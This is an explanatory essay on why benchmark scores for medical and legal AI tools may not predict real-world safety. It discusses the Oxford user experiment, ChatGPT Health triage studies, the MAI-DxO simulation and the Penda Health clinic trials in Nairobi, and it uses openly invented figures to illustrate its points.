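Some invented figures show how much depends on the later steps. Suppose nurses ask 10,000 questions a year and, after reweighting to real questions, 2% of the answers contain a severe error. Nurses act on 40% of those answers, the pharmacy or a colleague stops 90% of the resulting mistakes, and a quarter of the rest injure someone:

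10,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 2 injuries a year

Only the 2% comes from testing the chatbot's answers. If nurses came to trust the chatbot so much that they stopped ringing the pharmacy, and the safeguards then caught only half of the mistakes, the same chatbot would lead to 10 injuries a year.

Even an accurate count of injuries wouldn't show whether the chatbot makes care safer, because nurses make mistakes without one too. If they would injure four patients a year without the chatbot, two a year with it would be an improvement.

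*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes that designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" listing what their benchmark assumes about use. A hospital would then mark which assumptions hold on its wards. In the paper's example, patients use a model as a medical assistant, and one assumption fails because real conversations run over several turns.

### What each design tests

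| Design | Steps it tests | What a good result supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set: the model answers fixed questions | The version, and the questions if they match real ones | This version answers questions like these correctly | Users, decisions, safeguards, outcomes |
| Simulated case: the model asks for information and orders tests | The version, on a task closer to practice | It can work out what is wrong when its questions get clear answers | Real users, safeguards, outcomes |
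| User experiment: people use the model on set scenarios | Users and their decisions | People like these decide better with it than without it | Behaviour when the illness is real, safeguards, outcomes |
| Silent trial: the model runs on live cases, but staff don't see its output | Real questions and the current version | It is this accurate on this hospital's cases | What staff would do with its advice |
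| Monitored deployment: staff use it while researchers track problems | Real users, decisions and safeguards | Staff follow its advice this often, and these problems occur | What would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial: chance decides who uses it | All six steps together, in one place | It changes these outcomes here | Other places, later versions, rare harms |

(DECIDE-AI covers the reporting of early monitored deployments, and CONSORT-AI that of randomised trials.)

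The hospital could easily run a silent trial. For a month, the chatbot would answer every question that nurses phone through to the pharmacy, and pharmacists would compare its replies with their own after dealing with the call. No patient would be at risk. But the hospital wouldn't learn what nurses would type without a pharmacist on the line to ask for missing details, such as the patient's weight.

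### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested that step with members of the public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), they gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source that person would normally use. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

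| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Testing the models only on a question set would have produced just the top row, and anyone who saw only the 94.9% would have expected the models to help a great deal.

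*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, attributes the drop to both people and models. Users left out information or misread the first reply, while models focused too narrowly on a single term or gave inconsistent answers about similar symptoms. It would be unfair to blame users for all of this, because a doctor would ask for the missing information, and a product for the public has to handle the way the public writes.

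The participants weren't ill, so they may have made less effort than they would with their own chest pain. They also couldn't notice anything that the scenario didn't mention. The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. The experiment does show that a model can score highly on its own without benefiting the people who use it.

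Researchers still often skip this step. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested whether chatbots could judge how urgently someone needs psychiatric help. By design, every message contained all the facts needed to choose the right level of urgency, but real users often leave some out. The chatbots also gave little warning of their mistakes. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 that underrated an emergency.

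### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it could tell people how urgently to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with objective data such as lab results and one without. They also varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the chatbot's judgement. This produced 960 responses.

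The chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. According to the widely quoted result, it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it chose a less urgent letter than D. The study's supplement shows where that figure comes from.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
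|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The 51.6% is 33 of the 64 responses in the first two rows. Ramaswamy and colleagues added the other four emergencies after a reviewer objected to the small number of cases. With all six included, the rate would be 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the product misses emergencies in use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers picked. The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 responses aren't separate tests if changing details such as race barely affects the answers.

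The chatbot also overestimated how urgently patients needed care. When the patient could safely stay at home, it recommended a doctor or the emergency department 65% of the time, and 95% of the time when the message contained no objective data. Such errors are rarely fatal, but they could overcrowd clinics and emergency departments.

### Objections to the format

Ramaswamy and colleagues prompted the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer wrote that patients wouldn't type such prompts and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The researchers replied that a fixed format made the results reproducible, and added the forced choice to their limitations. They also argued that real messages would be less complete and less clear, so their error rates were probably a lower bound.

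In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used other models to test how much the format matters. They began with 17 scenarios of their own, on which five models scored 6.4 points higher with natural messages than with the exam-style prompt. On an asthma case, three of the five models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the format was responsible for the failures.

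When the researchers repeated the test with the original 60 vignettes, the result partly reversed. Six models scored 81.8% with the original prompt but 78.7% when the same facts were given in a patient's words and the models answered freely. The next table shows how often the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
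|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 21% |

The 50% is less alarming once we read the answers behind it. For symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two model graders, told to convert each answer into a letter by scoring the main recommendation and ignoring the "if", often chose C. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A patient who followed such advice might reach hospital within the hour, but one who never did the check might not.

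These results weaken the claim that the original error rates are a lower bound, since putting the messages in a patient's words raised or lowered accuracy depending on how the models had to answer. But they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not the product, and used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. They acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders score it. They also narrowed their original title by adding the word "only".

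The reference standard for the asthma result is disputed. The three physicians who set the answers agreed closely (kappa 0.90 across all the vignettes), but a clinician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice. The ketoacidosis failures are harder to dismiss. In five of 16 responses to a patient whose lab results showed the condition, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and it named the diagnosis in several of its explanations. The six other models recommended the emergency department for that patient every time, in all four formats.

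The patient could not reply to the chatbot in either study, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that people use health chatbots over several turns. They suggest a test with scripted answers, so that a chatbot could ask for a glucose reading and get one before making its recommendation.

### MAI-DxO and simulated diagnosis

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, lets the system ask questions. The system, MAI-DxO, is a set of AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses and checking one another's reasoning. In the simulation, it starts with a short summary of a patient, then has to ask for details and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. Another language model reveals each finding only on request. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the simulation.

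Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

This is much better evidence than an exam score, because deciding what to ask is a large part of diagnosis. But the size of the lead depends on the comparison. iNews24's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a Korean news report, says that physicians scored 22% on the 304 hard cases without reference materials, so access to textbooks and web searches raised their score by 14 points. The report also cites an objection from TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas a real hospital would give such cases to specialists or a team. The lead was 47 points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones,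 and the lead on typical cases matters more to most emergency departments.

The simulated patient also has a complete record and answers every question clearly, while many of the Oxford participants couldn't convey a scenario they had just read. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the right treatment, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft's next step is a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

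### Live care in Nairobi

Two studies of a single tool show how results for rated errors can differ from results for patient outcomes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to open a red alert before they can continue.

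*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose model the tool used. Independent physicians looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Because the sample was random, its error rates apply to all the visits.

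Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 55% of visits to 48%. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so a study that relied on the model grader would have reported a much larger benefit. How patients felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

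Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and 9,691 patients took part between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

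The tool looks slightly harmful in those raw figures, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at another, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 saw one with it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because that interval includes no difference, the trial didn't show a benefit, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

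A modest benefit could still be worthwhile. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost about four cents per patient. If the estimate is right, using the model for 200 patients would prevent one failure on average and cost about $8.

The tool clearly reduced rated errors but changed outcomes little. One likely reason is that most of these patients recover whatever the clinician does. Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure.

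Officers often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those visits and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officers' decisions on whether to follow it were unjustified in 71.6%.

The third possible reason is that some of the fall in errors came from better note-taking. The physicians in the earlier study judged care from the notes, so an officer who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would seem to have made an error. In the trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with the tool wrote more complete notes.

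The safety findings also depend on which outputs reviewers checked. Before the first study, Penda's own staff had checked 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The experts in the trial judged 4.2% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Those alerts are a different population because they come only from visits where the tool detected a serious problem. Reviewers who see only red alerts can't find a dangerous mistake that the tool marked green.

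Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in this trial, and reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to it. But the interval for the odds of death or admission runs from 70% lower to 94% higher, so the trial could have missed a substantial increase in rare harms.

### When a lawyer checks the answer

In legal research, a lawyer who reads the cases before relying on them is a strong safeguard. Whether the lawyer does this affects what an error rate implies about safety, and can even change which tool is safer. The figures below are invented.

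| Per 1,000 answers | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an irrelevant or invented case | 80 | 0 |
| Misreads a relevant case | 20 | 60 |
| **Total errors** | 100 | 60 |
| **Errors left after a lawyer reads every case** | 18 | 30 |

The last row is based on the assumption that a lawyer who opens the cited case will catch 90% of irrelevant or invented cases but only half of the misreadings. A tenant facing eviction who checks nothing is better off with tool B, which makes 60 errors instead of 100, while a careful lawyer is better off with tool A because most of its errors are easy to spot.

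Tool A is safer only if lawyers check more than about 77% of the answers. It isn't known whether they do, and court filings with invented citations show only that some people don't. A firm could find out by planting a few wrong citations in internal research memos and counting how many its lawyers catch. It could then tell which tool suits it, which it can't do from the vendors' error rates alone.

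### Should benchmarks justify deployment?

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks should help researchers find promising models but should never justify using one on patients. Its main evidence is that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark scores brought clinical benefits. It calls for more studies that follow systems in use, and for policies that reward developers for running such studies. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) similarly recommends treating benchmarks as diagnostic tools, with separate scores for different abilities instead of one average.

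The Oxford experiment and the Penda trial support the main claim. But if systems with modest scores sometimes help patients, benchmarks are also an imperfect way to choose which systems to try. A hospital that tried only the highest-scoring model might miss the one its nurses would have used best.

Speed is the best argument for relying on benchmarks more than the position paper recommends. Ramaswamy and colleagues finished their main test four days after ChatGPT Health launched. The Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, developers had released several newer generations of models. If every deployment had to wait for a trial, hospitals would always be choosing among old models, and patients would miss any benefit from newer ones in the meantime.

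Quick tests can also reveal failures serious enough to stop a launch. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and it displayed its crisis message in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the message appeared all 16 times when the user gave only symptoms and history, but never when the user added lab results and vital signs. A developer can see that this needs fixing without knowing how often people mention lab results, and should not wait for a trial that counts deaths.

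This argument is stronger for rejecting a product on benchmark results than for approving one. Even a rejection needs care, because a test's format can cause a failure. One of the models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested never chose the emergency department for the asthma case when it had to answer with a letter, but always recommended it in free text. A hospital that saw only the letter answers might have rejected a model that gave sound advice. Before acting on a surprising failure, testers should check whether it also occurs in another format.

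Having only a benchmark as evidence is a reason to limit how people use the product. The hospital could begin by letting the chatbot draft replies for pharmacists, who would check each one before a nurse saw it. The pharmacists would probably save less time than the vendor promises, but the hospital would learn how often they have to correct the chatbot.

The two kinds of evidence can also support each other. A trial shows what staff do with a tool, and a fixed set of questions shows whether a new version answers at least as well as the one in the trial. This matters in practice because Penda designed its tool so that it could easily swap in a different model. The hospital could rerun its 1,000 questions after every update and repeat the silent trial after a large one.

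Nobody has yet shown that a model will reproduce an earlier model's trial results if it scores as well or better. A new version might be more accurate but twice as wordy, so that a busy nurse reads only the first line. The hospital would have to watch nurses using it to find out whether this happens.
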